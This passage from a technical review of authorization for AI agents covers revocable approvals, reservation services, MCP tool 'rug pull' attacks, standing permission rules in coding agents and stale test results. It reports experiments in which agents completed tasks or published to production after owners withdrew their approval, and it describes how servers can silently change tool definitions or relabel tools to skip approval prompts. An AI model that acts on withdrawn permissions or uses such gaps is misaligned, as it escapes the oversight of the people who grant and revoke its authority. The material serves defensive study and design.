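All the withdrawals in that experiment came before the approval service issued a reservation. Santos-Grueiro tested withdrawal during a reservation's lifetime only with simulated clock ticks.

A reservation can also keep the fact that an approval depends on from changing. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a team that has spent 9 credits of a daily limit of 10. Two agents each request a transfer of 1 credit from different accounts. Each request is within the limit when the software checks it, but together the transfers bring spending to 11. If one request waits for a person's approval, the other can use the last credit in the meantime, and the approval then authorizes an overspend.

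Peng and Wu's system, MasuGate, either sets the credit aside while the person decides or checks the budget again afterwards. Setting the credit aside keeps the approval usable. If MasuGate checks again instead, it may have to tell the approver that the answer came too late. In a test with 256 competing requests, systems that coordinated the check with the spending allowed exactly 50. Cedar, a widely used policy engine, received the budget as ordinary request data in this test and allowed about 81 on average.

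### What the proofs assume

Santos-Grueiro checked the model in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The main theorem is that every change the service makes has a valid justification at the moment of the change. This holds for any sequence of events in which approvers withdraw, versions advance and users cancel work between writes. A second theorem is that each reservation works at most once, only for the change it names, and only within the time limit above.

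The proofs assume that every protected change goes through the service, that the check and the write are one step, that the policy lists every fact that matters, and that the clocks stay within their bound. The stronger result, that each change has a live approval given for the current version, also depends on honest issuers, identifiers that nobody reuses, and a policy that requires a premise.

Santos-Grueiro also proved counterexamples showing where the guarantee fails. An unauthorized change can get through if a program can write without going through the service, or if the service relies on an earlier check. An incomplete policy can allow a forbidden change even when the check is perfect and indivisible. The proofs don't establish that the Python programs match the model, and they leave out crashes, policy changes, and how long the service keeps its list of used nonces. Because they compare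 version numbers, they also assume that a ticket never returns to an earlier version number, as it might after someone restores a backup.

### What agents do when an approval ends

If agents reliably noticed withdrawn approvals, the services would have less to catch. Santos-Grueiro's 18-task experiment, in which an owner withdrew the approval or changed its conditions partway through, tested a tool for looking up the status as well as silence and a notice of the change. Each model had 36 runs per condition. The counts are of tasks completed without permission, on a path with no protection at the service:

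| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which it used the tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |

The notice worked much better than the tool because it didn't depend on the agent looking up the status. GPT nearly always looked it up and did almost as well with the tool as with the notice. Sonnet looked it up in a third of its runs. Of Qwen's 15 failures with the notice, 12 came from sending the preparation and the final write together, before any notice could arrive.

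Fable's figures exclude the runs that Anthropic's cybersecurity safety filter blocked. The filter, which also catches harmless security work, blocked every run of three tasks and none of six others, so the remaining runs aren't a random sample.

When the service enforced the rule, some agents found another permitted way to finish. Each model had 108 protected runs with a change. In 42 of them the agent could recover, for example by rereading a ticket to get a current premise, and in the other 66 the right outcome was to stop. GPT recovered in 30 of the 42 runs, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. Fable's provider answered in only 29 of the 42, and Fable recovered in all of those.

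A similar pattern appeared when agents fixed real bugs with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The release instructions told them to publish to staging, under a separate approval, if they lost permission for production. GPT, Sonnet and Fable published to production in all 12 runs in which the release service checked only the code. When the service also checked the approval, it allowed all 12 publications whose approval was still valid and none whose approval the owner had silently revoked. After those refusals, the agents published to staging in 11 runs and stopped in one. None looked up the approval's status before first trying to publish. Qwen and Gemma published in only 2 of 32 runs, mostly because they ran out of steps, so their results provide little evidence about withdrawn approvals.

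Ordinary measures of success don't detect when an agent acts on a withdrawn approval. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable permission to three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a public benchmark, and withdrew it just before the agent's first change. Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet completed all three tasks anyway. The official scorer gave them full marks because it compares only the final database with the expected one.

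An agent may also retrieve a withdrawn permission from its own long-term memory. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested five memory systems containing policies marked as revoked. None withheld revoked policies in every case, and agents acted on what they retrieved even when their instructions explicitly forbade it. Querying the same memory again didn't help, since it could return the same revoked policy. The researchers propose a filter between the memory and the agent that removes policies it can identify as revoked or replaced.

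### Approvals that wait in a framework

The gap arises in LangChain, a common product. Its approval step displays the facts when the model requests a change, accepts the person's answer later, and then runs the tool without rereading the facts. The model gets no turn between its request and the tool run, so even a careful model can't intervene.

Santos-Grueiro ran twelve scripted cases through LangChain 1.4.4. Without protection, LangChain carried out all 14 requested writes, including eight that had no current approval. With CommitGate attached to the tool call and a second check in the ticket service, none of the eight went through. Six attempts failed before the tool ran, and three more failed at the ticket service, including one whose approval was withdrawn after the first check. Every write with a current approval succeeded, including one that a second approver had approved after the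 first withdrew their approval. When Santos-Grueiro removed the coherence check, the system accepted a mixture of two approvals, much like the one in the ticket example.

Five models then chose their own tool calls. They attempted 131 writes, and the protected system carried out the 62 that had a current approval and refused the other 69. In one case, an approval became stale without any outside event. Every model put two changes to a ticket in a single message, and the approver accepted both while the ticket was at version 7. The first write moved the ticket to version 8, which made the second approval stale. For all five models, LangChain without the protection carried out the second write, and the protected system refused it.

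Whether that refusal is useful depends on the two changes. If the first closes a ticket and the second promises the customer a refund, a person should probably look again. If one adds a label and the other adds a comment, the refusal just delays the work.

### Delay and contention

CommitGate adds little delay. Santos-Grueiro compared it with a simpler program that checked the same evidence for the same policy, first on a desktop and then on cloud machines. CommitGate took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer to admit a request. Part of this difference is noise, since identical code differed by up to 0.19 milliseconds between the two setups on a single cloud machine. Because both programs check evidence, the difference doesn't show how much time checking adds compared with no check. The whole sequence of admission, reservation and write took about 47 to 57 milliseconds, including 2.4 to 3.0 milliseconds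 from running the services on separate machines.

Contention matters more. When sixteen workers tried to change the same target at once, only one (6.25%) succeeded. All sixteen had reserved the same version, so once the first write created a new version, the other fifteen reservations no longer matched. With four workers, one write per burst (25%) succeeded. When every worker had its own target and a ten-second reservation, all the writes succeeded.

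A longer lifetime doesn't help the fifteen, because it doesn't bring back the old version. It only lets a withdrawn approval keep working for longer. A very short lifetime can run out before the client uses the reservation. On the desktop, where all sixteen workers shared one client program, the program took a median of 342 milliseconds to use a reservation, so almost none succeeded with a lifetime of 100 milliseconds. Giving each worker its own program cut that delay to about 21 milliseconds, and with separate targets on cloud machines, more than 95% of the writes then arrived in time. Before choosing a lifetime, an operator should therefore measure how long clients take to use a reservation.

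### Naming too few facts, or too many

CTA protects only against changes in the facts that a policy names, and it is easy to leave out changes to the agent itself. Zhang and Zhang point out that an agent may load a new skill, gain a tool or hand work to another agent while an approval stands, so the agent that acts is no longer the one the user assessed. They attach to each grant a list of changes that it may survive. Any other change suspends the grant, even if the next action is within its limits. A CTA policy could do the same if its author included such a list as a premise.

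Tying an approval to too many facts causes unnecessary refusals. In Santos-Grueiro's LangChain tests, each approval covered the whole version of a ticket, so a change to a field the agent had never read caused four refusals for Qwen and three for each of the other models. A separate test had nine harmless cases, in which someone changed an unrelated record, replaced an approval for a different action, or withdrew one of two valid approvals. The system refused all nine when it used one counter for the whole service, but allowed all nine when each claim covered only the facts relevant to its own action.

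The right choice depends on what would have changed the approver's mind. A new comment on a ticket usually wouldn't, but a new refund amount would. People who know the business must decide this in advance for every kind of action, because it can't be determined from a proof or a signature. *Matoi* (2026) suggests that software can avoid repeated work after a configuration change by reusing its earlier analysis of what an action can cause, if the change didn't affect that analysis. The software must still check revocation and shared limits every time.

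The evidence for CTA has a related weakness. In the 18-task experiment, the protected service and the program that judged the results applied the same rule, so the protected path was certain to show no unauthorized changes. The result confirms that the software follows its policy, but it can't reveal whether the policy leaves out a fact it should check. The LangChain test is somewhat stronger, because the judging program used only the owners' logs and none of CommitGate's code.

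### Designs that check a single permit

Other recent systems also check authority just before an action, but they track one permit or one chain of records per action. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) addresses the steps before the permit is issued. Suppose a policy check approves a payment to "merchant 9", and a later component looks up the account number. If that component substitutes an attacker's account and the system then issues a permit, the permit will match the fraudulent payment. CONTINUITY therefore requires a signed record of every step, and a trusted directory must confirm the match between merchant and account. Just before the payment, the service also rechecks revocation, the current policy and the caller's identity.

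Zheng and Yang tested it on 2,560 simulated attacks and 700 harmless tasks. None of the attacks caused a harmful change, and all the harmless tasks went through. A version that combined a policy check with a final permit, but didn't verify the steps between them, failed in 65.6% of the attacks. The researchers designed all the attacks, using 20 variations on each of 128 combinations of fault and setting. They also simplified the handling of withdrawn approvals by keeping the service's records in memory. Rechecking revocation at the moment of the write is easy when the list of revoked grants is in the same memory as the write, but the reservation problem arises when the list is stored elsewhere.

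*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) ties each approval to one chain of attempts, so a replacement attempt inherits the old one's reservation. The outside provider must also enforce the approved version of the resource. If the provider can join a single transaction, a withdrawal counts if it arrives before the change itself. Otherwise it must arrive before AID-Guard records the attempt for sending, and a later withdrawal doesn't recall the request. Xu and colleagues use a similar cutoff in CapLease, whose ledger puts the withdrawal and the start of execution in a definite order.

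AID-Guard blocked all 44 attacks in a test where the attacker fully controlled the agent. In its strictest setting, though, the share of harmless tasks that agents completed fell by 35 to 44 percentage points.

Santos-Grueiro compared how these designs handle the same situations, running CONTINUITY's published code and judging AID-Guard from its description:

| Situation | CTA | CONTINUITY | AID-Guard |
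|---|---|---|---|
| Approval withdrawn, resource unchanged | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Approval stands, resource has a new version | refuses | accepts | refuses |
| Approval withdrawn after a permit or reservation is issued | accepts until expiry | refuses | not stated |
| Another complete approval still stands | finds and accepts it | accepts it if the caller presents it | not stated |

CTA and CONTINUITY thus have opposite weaknesses. CONTINUITY let a permit for version 7 change a ticket at version 8 because it didn't check the ticket's version. CTA's reservation keeps an approval usable for a short time after it is withdrawn. Both gaps result from design decisions, and a developer could close either one with some tradeoff.

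*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) presents a rival system, BSC-R, and a less favorable test of CTA. BSC-R uses a secret key to compute a code from the exact action, selected current authorization facts and a nonce. The service recomputes the facts before acting and refuses if they no longer match. In Shu's own test, BSC-R stopped all 4,403 invalid actions and allowed all 5,899 valid ones. Binding only the action let through 60.5% of the invalid ones, and binding only the authorization facts let through 39.0%, so both parts are necessary.

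Shu then ran several systems on CONTINUITY's attacks. BSC-R made an invalid change in 25% of them, a reimplementation of Santos-Grueiro's system in 44.5%, and CONTINUITY in none. Santos-Grueiro replies that the reimplementation used a different policy and a different enforcement point, and that the attacks include faults in the origin and translation of data, which CTA's policy didn't cover. The reply is fair, but it also confirms that a system can miss faults its policy doesn't cover. BSC-R went from no errors on Shu's test to 25% on CONTINUITY's for the same reason, and CONTINUITY had the advantage of being tested on attacks its own designers wrote. These percentages mostly measure how well each system's list of facts matches the test's.

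Shu also reports the opposite mistake. An earlier version of BSC-R required the approval record to have the same internal identifier at both checks. The test system sometimes generated a new record with identical permissions, and BSC-R treated this as a withdrawal. Shu fixed this by comparing who may do what under which policy, instead of the identifier.

### Withdrawing permission for work already under way

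When a user withdraws an approval, the system may also have to stop work that the agent has already handed to other systems. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task that has placed a message in a queue and reserved something with an outside provider. The user cancels the task, the system revokes its access token, and the program on the user's computer exits. All three steps report success. But the message is already in the queue, and a worker on another machine can still turn the reservation into a purchase.

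Stopping that worker may also be wrong, because it may serve a second user whose permission is still valid. Letting it continue unchanged is just as wrong, since it could finish the first user's work on the second user's authority. Zhu and Wang's protocol first blocks new permissions under the withdrawn approval, then has each provider refuse further changes that rely on that approval and accounts for every message in transit. Work with independent permission continues only after the system explicitly moves it to that permission. If a provider can't determine whether something is still pending, the result is "indeterminate", and a timeout never counts as success.

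In simulated tests, two runs that only canceled the task still accepted a late change, as did one that ended the approval without blocking changes at the provider. The runs that ended the approval and blocked changes at the provider refused the late change, even after a restart.

The system also needs to record how each permission was granted. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an organization that has authorized agent 1, which has authorized agent 2 to export data. If the organization withdraws agent 1's permission, agent 2 must stop, unless the organization has also authorized agent 2 directly. A list of current permissions would be the same with or without that direct authorization, so the system could not use it to determine whether agent 2 may continue.

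They prove that such hidden differences multiply quickly. Take a chain in which the organization authorizes agent 1, agent 1 authorizes agent 2, and so on to agent N. Extra grants that skip ahead along the chain change nobody's current access, and there are N(N−1)/2 possible ones. Any of them can decide who keeps access after later withdrawals. So at least

2^(N(N−1)/2)

different histories look the same now and require different decisions later. For ten agents that is 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion. Storing the differences takes only 45 bits, so this is no burden for a database, but a short summary in a model's context can easily leave out the grant that matters.

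Choi and colleagues tested four open-weight models on 16 pairs of such cases, counting a pair as correct only if the model got both cases right. Given an extract of the history limited to 256 tokens, the models got 0 to 2 pairs right. When a trusted service also reported whether the action was currently allowed, they got 15 or 16 pairs right.

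## Standing approvals that cover many actions

A coding agent may run a project's tests dozens of times in an afternoon. Few developers want to approve each run, so coding agents let them approve actions in advance. A developer can allow a command from now on, allow every command with a given prefix, trust a folder, or turn off approval prompts until the session ends.

The harness stores the user's answer as a rule and compares later tool calls with it. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) describes how Claude Code does this with a settings file that lists allowed and denied patterns, such as `Bash(npm run test *)`, which allows any shell command that begins with "npm run test". Claude Code runs allowed calls without asking the user and asks about calls that no rule covers. Codex has a coarser setting, in which the user chooses whether its sandbox lets commands only read, also write inside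 the project, or do anything.

### From one action to a class

When a person approves a single action, the harness can store that action's digest and later test for equality. It can't do this for a pattern, because no command exists yet when the person approves. It has to test whether each new call belongs to the approved class, and the stored rule has to define that class. For the test command, a complete rule might look like this:

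| Entry | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved | dana | another user's agent relies on the rule |
| Agent and session | main agent, session s-204 | a sub-agent or a later session inherits it |
| Tool | shell, with a digest of its definition | the tool changes under the same name |
| Fixed and open fields | "npm run test", then any test name | a longer command passes |
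| Permitted effects | read the project, write to the test folder | the command does more than its text suggests |
| Uses and expiry | 50 runs, until 18:00 | the rule outlives the task |

Claude Code's stored rules only partly bind an approval to a specific action. Wang found that a persistent "always allow" rule doesn't record the session in which the user created it, and that the matching ignores which agent makes the call. The matching also accepted an approved command with a second command appended, although the rule contained no wildcard.

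### Tools that change under the same name

Approving a tool is also a standing approval. Under MCP, a server gives each tool a name, a description and an input schema, which lists the arguments the tool accepts. The model uses this definition to decide when and how to use the tool. The server can change the definition after the tool is approved, and a new description can also influence how the agent uses its other tools. Security writers call such a change a rug pull when it is deliberate.

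The fix is to store a digest of the tool's definition with the approval. The client, the program that connects the agent to the server, computes the digest again before passing a definition to the model. If the digest differs, the client blocks the tool and shows the user what changed. Waxell's *MCP Rug Pull Attack* describes a product that does this with the name, description and input schema. SecureW2's *MCP Rug Pull Attacks* describes ETDI, a proposal that also requires a signature on every version. The signature shows who published the new definition, but the user still has to decide whether to accept it.

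The digest should also cover the tool's annotations, which are the server's labels for how the tool behaves. Otherwise, a server could relabel a tool as read-only and stop clients from asking for approval before running it. Outreach, a sales software company, tells developers that most MCP clients run tools labeled read-only without asking. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the current specification page, requires clients to treat these labels as untrusted unless the server is trusted.

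The specification's rules on consent are less precise. The Model Context Protocol (2025) revision of November 2025 requires explicit consent before a client invokes any tool but doesn't specify whether one consent can cover later calls. Under the July 2026 revision, servers that support change notices should announce when their list of tools changes, and they must state how long a client may treat the list as fresh. Both rules help the client decide when to refetch the list, but neither requires it to ask the user again. PolicyLayer's *MCP rug pull*, written before July, found no way in the specification to require a new approval, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) list of changes since November doesn't add one. The July revision also removed sessions from the protocol, so a client that offers "allow for this session" has to define and record the session itself.

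Evidence about what clients do is mostly second-hand. *Why MCP security is different* cites a 2025 finding by Elastic Security Labs that most clients didn't ask for approval again when a description changed. Waxell, which sells a remedy, cites a July 2026 study in which none of eight techniques for hiding a change triggered a new approval request. PolicyLayer had found no confirmed attack on a production system by April 2026.

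A digest check can miss a change if the client works from an old copy of the tool list, because that copy still matches the approved digest even if the server is already running something else. Several popular client toolkits keep such copies by default, according to tianpan.co's *The MCP Tool List Grew Mid-Session and Your Agent Called a Tool* (2026).

Even a current definition covers only the tool's text. As Zhang and Zhang point out, an unchanged tool may call a different program on a remote server. If the tool runs locally, the client can include its files in the digest. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) describes a design by Zhu and Wang that does this for skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for agents. The design ties the approval to everything the skill depends on and checks those dependencies again at each use. The client can't inspect a remote tool's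 program, so the user has to limit what the tool can access.

### An approved commit that included too much

Wang tested whether Claude Code keeps to what a person has approved when nobody is attacking it. Each of seven tests gave the agent a harmless task and a stored permission, and produced 19 or 20 valid runs. The tests looked for two kinds of failure, both of which require that the harness ran a call c without asking again:

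```
failure  ⇔  ¬Admits(c)  ∨  Effects(c, σ) ⊈ Permitted(c)
```

In the first kind, the grant doesn't admit the call, for example because a different agent makes it. In the second, the grant admits the call, but the call does more than the grant's wording permits. The symbol σ stands for the state of the computer, including its settings and installed scripts, which matters because the same command can have different effects on different machines.

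The commit test shows the second kind. The user had approved exactly `git commit -m "wip"`. The project's pre-commit hook, a script that Git runs before each commit, added every changed file. An unfinished edit to a notes file therefore went into the commit in 9 of 20 runs (45%, 95% confidence interval 26% to 66%). In eight of those runs, the agent had sent the approved command unchanged.

The 45% depends on how the agent worded its command. All nine commits that went through included the notes. In ten other runs, the agent tried a narrower commit, such as one limited to the source file, and Claude Code refused because the text didn't match the rule, even though these commits would have included less than the ones it allowed. In the remaining run, the agent never tried to commit.

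The other tests produced these results, with the last column showing a defense that Wang built:

| What the grant covered | What Wang looked for | Kind of failure | Failed runs | With the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a command, in an earlier session | use in a new session | call not admitted | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| one script, for the main agent | a sub-agent running it | call not admitted | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
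| fetching pages from one website | network access through the shell | call not admitted | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| the project's test command | its script reading a file the rule didn't name | effect too wide | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| one exact commit command | an extra file in the commit | effect too wide, except in one run | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| displaying files with "cat" | a different program named "cat" changing a file | effect too wide | 20 of 20 | not tested |

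A seventh test concerned the wording of the approval request. In 2 of 20 runs, the description omitted the name of the file the command touched.

In one run of the "cat" test, the model considered using its file-reading permission to change a file, but decided that this would go beyond what the user had allowed. By then, its earlier "cat" command had already changed the file. The model's judgment was sound, but it lacked information about which program "cat" referred to.

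### Why the token stopped only some failures

Wang's defense, called Approval Token, computes a code from seven facts with a secret key:

```
token = H_key(user, agent, session, tool,
              digest of arguments, scope, expiry)
```

Only software that holds the key can compute a valid code. Before each call, a separate checking program looks for an approved pattern that covers it. The program then computes the code from the call's actual agent, session and tool and searches for a stored token with the same value. For a pattern, the arguments entry contains the pattern itself, because nobody knew the exact command at approval.

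If a sub-agent uses the main agent's approval, or the approval is used in a different session, the code differs and the checking program rejects the request. In the commit test, the user, agent, session, tool, command and scope are all as approved and the token hasn't expired, so the code matches, and the hook adds the notes file afterwards. Comparing those entries more strictly wouldn't help, because none of them has changed. The token stopped only one commit run, which had a second command attached and so failed the token's exact matching.

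The figures in the last column come from replaying 118 recorded runs through the checking program. Wang also ran six new sessions, three with a sub-agent and three with a mismatched session. The program blocked the call in all six, and none finished its task. In the sub-agent sessions, the instructions barred the main agent from running the script itself, which left no permitted way to do the work. Wang didn't test whether the token can allow a delegation the user wants while blocking one the user doesn't.

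The study is a working draft from September 2026, and its failure counts depend on a policy that Wang wrote. Under that policy, a permission ends with its session unless the settings extend it. But someone who clicks "always allow" may well want the permission to work tomorrow, and a developer who approves a test command may expect the tests to read other files in the project. Wang doesn't claim to know what users intend. Wang also invented the earlier session, by writing the rule into the settings in advance and giving the token a made-up session number.

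The environments were artificial too, since Wang planted the hook and the substitute program. The harness also added a summary of an earlier session to every run in the main study, so the runs weren't fully independent. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often such failures happen in ordinary work, but they show that the tested version of Claude Code ran these calls without comparing the facts that had changed or checking what the commands would do. A weakness of the token prototype was that it kept the secret key in a file that the agent's user account could read.

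All the results come from Claude Code with one model. Wang tried to repeat the study on Codex, but the test couldn't observe an approval step for individual calls in its non-interactive mode. Wang couldn't reach the official documentation to check whether this was intended. Cursor had no interface for such a test.

### Approving what a command sets off

Checking whether the project had changed since the approval wouldn't have caught the commit hook, because the hook was there before the user approved anything. The user needed to know beforehand what the hook would do. *Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies how to provide that information. Its title is similar to that of Wang's paper, but it covers a narrower subject, approval records that name the command correctly but omit some of its effects.

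They call these transitive effects, because one command starts a script, which starts another, and so on. In their example, an agent asked to install the packages for Vite, a web development tool. The approval record showed that the command would start a process. The installation also ran a follow-up script and wrote a file to the project. An approval is complete in their sense if, for every run t that the command can lead to,

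```
Effects(t) ⊆ Effects in the approval record
```

The record must include every effect that occurs, though it may also list some that don't. Zhang and colleagues use six broad classes of effect: starting processes, writing files, changing environment settings, using the network, using containers and using MCP.

Researchers compared 111 approval records with what happened afterwards. Forty of the records omitted at least one class of effect. Adding general knowledge of what such commands do reduced this to 17, and reading the project's configuration files reduced it to 13. All 13 came from small test setups the researchers had built. In 11 runs on real public projects, the corresponding counts were 10, 2 and 0.

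The extra information is necessary. Suppose two installations have identical records, but one should run and the other needs another question. A rule that uses only the record must give both the same chance of running. The correct chances are 1 for the first and 0 for the second, so no such rule can be right every time, even if it decides at random.

The researchers then predicted the effects of 18 tasks before running them, using projects they hadn't examined. Seventeen of the tasks reached execution. Their method found 77% of the effects on average from the command alone, and 93% with the configuration files. The number of effects missing from the records fell from 10 to 3.

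The better records came with many more questions. The researchers' policy asked for another decision in 17 of the 18 tasks. In 9 of the 17 that ran, the simpler record had already listed every class of effect the command had. The policy was deliberately cautious, and a different one could ask less often using the same predictions.

The six classes are also too broad for Wang's commit test. A commit writes files whether or not it includes the notes, so "writes files" would describe both outcomes. The record would have to name the files, and Zhang and colleagues say their method allows that much detail.

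Listing the relevant files can be hard, though. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* found that in 296 of 542 commits, the approved file stayed the same while related files changed. An agent that had to name the related files gave five different sets for one task. This suggests that software should work out the list from the project rather than rely on the agent to supply it.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes another approach, in which a system runs a command, reports its effects to a second model, and keeps the result only if that model approves. The second model also looks for changes that will take effect later, such as a new script that runs at the next commit. The designers tell it not to treat a lack of observed network activity as proof of safety. Such a system could catch the extra file in the commit without asking a person, but it could not undo a message that the command had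 already sent to another computer.

### How broad a grant should be

Narrow grants are easier to judge because each covers one exact action, whereas nobody can foresee everything that `npm run test *` will do next month. The argument for broad grants is that people stop reading approval requests when they get too many. Kodathala and colleagues tested repeated requests, but they used simulated approvers, so their results don't show how quickly real people lose attention.

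Zhang and Zhang treat this as a question of what should end a grant:

| What the grant depends on | What ends it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| the session, with full access | the end of the session | nothing that changes in between prompts a new question |
| one action | that action | the most questions |
| the agent's exact state | any change at all | many harmless changes end it |
| the tool definitions | a changed definition | misses changes to memory, sub-agents, safeguards and the stage of the work |
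| a list of acceptable changes and a fixed limit | any change not on the list | someone has to write the list and choose the limit |

The stage of the work is easy to overlook. An agent that moves from testing code to publishing it keeps the same model, tools and settings, but its next mistake could affect customers.

Several designs cover more than a single action but less than a whole session. One leaves some fields open within limits, such as up to five payments of at most $50 each to one supplier until Friday. Kodathala and colleagues require everything the user hasn't explicitly left open to match exactly, which is how their gateway blocked attempts to extend a grant to a new recipient. This rule wouldn't stop the commit hook, though, because the hook changes none of the fields.

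Limiting the number of uses restricts the total damage even when each use looks right. Zhang and Zhang count protected actions instead of minutes, so an idle agent doesn't use up its permission. *Agenra* (2026) describes the strictest version, in which a permit covers one exact call and counts as used even if the tool then fails. This prevents a second attempt on the same permit, but a user with an unreliable mail server would have to approve the same message repeatedly.

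Short leases limit how long an unneeded permission remains available. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) sets the maximum time by dividing a constant by a weight for the kind of access. With a constant of 60 minutes, an agent may hold read permission for 60 minutes and write permission for 20. The agent can give a permission back early, and the issuer withdraws it on expiry whether or not the agent cooperates. These times follow from the chosen constant and weights, so they aren't evidence that 20 minutes is the right limit. A lease also doesn't protect against a hook that runs within a second of an approved command.

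Sandbox limits apply to the effects themselves, whatever command caused them. Zhang and Zhang's version is a ceiling that the user sets with the grant and only the user can raise. Good test results may justify using more of the authority below the ceiling, but they can't raise it, because the agent may have influenced those results. The proof that an agent never exceeds the ceiling is a chain:

```
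actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ active authority ⊆ ceiling
```

The first link fails if the monitor reads only the command, as in the commit test, where the hook did something the command didn't specify. The monitor therefore has to control what running programs do, for example by checking their requests to the operating system. Zhang and Zhang give a formal model but no measurements, so it is unknown how often such a system would interrupt useful work.

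A sandbox limited to the project folder would still have allowed the extra file in Wang's test, because the notes were in that folder. The harness could catch it by trying the commit in a copy of the project and showing the user which files the commit would include.

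## Test results and code reviews after the code changes

A passing test run can support many actions, much as a standing approval does. A team may rely on one run to merge a change, deploy it to staging and release it a week later. That is reasonable as long as everything the run depended on stays the same, and a run depends on more than the code under test. Suppose the tests for a shop's checkout page pass at 10:00:

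| What the run used | A change that makes the result stale | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| the checkout code | an agent edits it | digest of its files |
| other project code that it calls | a colleague changes the rounding of prices | digests of those files |
| outside libraries | an update installs a new version | digest of the lockfile, which lists the exact versions |
| the test files | someone loosens an expected value | digest of the test files |
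| the test command | the tests move to another folder | the command, and how many tests ran |
| the environment | the test machine gets a newer database | digest of the system image the machine starts from |

Merging the checkout code with a colleague's work can change several of these at once.

### Choosing a key for a stored result

To reuse a result, a system stores it under a key, which is a digest it can recompute later. If the new digest matches the old one, the result still counts. In *Assay*, Tiwari, Vass and Singh (2026) present a tool that does this for claims such as "tests pass". They compare three keys: digests of the tested module (a folder of code) alone, of the whole repository, and of the module together with everything it depends on.

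Take a shop with five modules, where an arrow means "imports code from":

```
checkout → pricing, text
pricing  → money
search   → text
money    → (nothing)
text     → (nothing)
```

Let h(m) be the digest of module m's own files and H a hash function. The dependency hash c(m) then builds up from the bottom:

```
c(money)    = H( h(money) )
c(text)     = H( h(text) )
c(pricing)  = H( h(pricing), c(money) )
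c(search)   = H( h(search), c(text) )
c(checkout) = H( h(checkout), c(pricing), c(text) )
```

If a colleague edits "money", c(money) changes. That changes c(pricing), which in turn changes c(checkout). With made-up, shortened values, the three keys give these answers:

| Module | c(m) before | c(m) after | Dependency hash | Module's own digest | Repository digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| money | 3f1a | b907 | stale | stale | stale |
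| pricing | 82c4 | 1de6 | stale | counts, wrongly | stale |
| checkout | e05b | 97fa | stale | counts, wrongly | stale |
| text | 6b2d | 6b2d | counts | counts | stale, needlessly |
| search | c418 | c418 | counts | counts | stale, needlessly |

The team could release a checkout page that nobody has tested with the new money code if it used the module's own digest as the key. Using the repository digest would make the team rerun the search tests for no reason.

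Tiwari and colleagues prove two properties of the dependency hash. If cone(m) is m plus everything it depends on, directly or through other modules, then, ignoring hash collisions,

```
the result for m is stale  ⇔  some module in cone(m) has changed
```

Soundness means that every such change makes the result stale. It holds because a changed file gives its module a new digest, and every hash further up includes the hashes below it. Minimality means that nothing else makes the result stale. It holds because the inputs to the hash stay the same if no module in the cone changes. Adding or removing an import can change the cone itself, but this also changes the hash because the import line is in one of the cone's files. Modules that import each other in a circle share one dependency hash.

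An edit therefore voids the results for the edited module and for the modules that depend on the edited code. An agent can list these results before it changes anything.

The hash covers whole modules, so correcting a typo in a comment in "money" voids the same three results as changing the arithmetic. *Executable Code Knowledge* (Gao, 2026) ties test results to single functions instead. Its prototype correctly classified 50 changes as making a result stale and 17 unrelated edits to the same files as leaving it valid. But the code digest covers only a function's own text, so it misses changes to other functions that the function calls.

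### How many results each key voids

Tiwari and colleagues tried the three keys on five public projects, with one stored result per module. They picked four modules at random, treated them as edited, and repeated this 100 times for each project. The repository digest voided every result each time:

| Project | Modules | Results voided by the dependency hash | Results voided by the module's own digest | Stale results the module's own digest missed |
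|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastAPI | 195 | 7.9% | 2.1% | 22.7% |
| Express | 35 | 16.6% | 11.4% | 27.8% |
| Axum | 90 | 66.3% | 4.4% | 67.6% |
| Flask | 16 | 66.7% | 25.0% | 45.7% |
| Gin | 7 | 81.9% | 57.1% | 29.3% |

The last column probably understates the problem. Its figures don't follow from the two columns before it, which suggests that they average the share missed in each trial, including the many trials in which the edits affected no other module. For Axum, the dependency hash voided 66.3% of results and the module's own digest voided 4.4%, so the digest missed 93% of the stale results over all trials. The same calculation gives 73% for FastAPI.

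FastAPI's 7.9% may be too optimistic for a different reason. Most of its modules are small documentation examples that depend on one central package, which random edits rarely hit. Editing that package affects 177 of the 195 modules, and developers had changed it in 38 commits over the previous 90 days, more than any other module. Real edits would therefore void more results than random ones do.

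Assay also includes a merge check that uses no language model. It compares digests, verifies signatures, and checks whether the test command succeeded and how many tests ran. In twelve scripted scenarios, it admitted the three honest changes and refused the other nine. It refused changes when the test results predated the edit, or when they covered the edited module but not the modules that depend on it. It also refused a change that replaced the failing test with a placeholder, because fewer tests ran than before. The same people designed the scenarios and the checks, and they haven't measured whether agents write better code with the tool.

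### Dependencies that imports don't show

The soundness proof assumes that the graph contains every dependency. Assay finds dependencies by reading import statements, and for most languages it does this with simple text patterns. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that this misses generated code and code that a program selects by name while running.

A separate tests folder is also missing from the cone of "checkout", because tests import the code they check and that code doesn't import the tests. Unless the claim names the tests folder as a second subject, someone can loosen an expected value and the old result still counts. Counting the tests wouldn't catch this, because the number stays the same. Outside libraries need similar treatment. Tiwari and colleagues suggest tying claims about known vulnerabilities to the lockfile's digest, and test results could be tied to it too.

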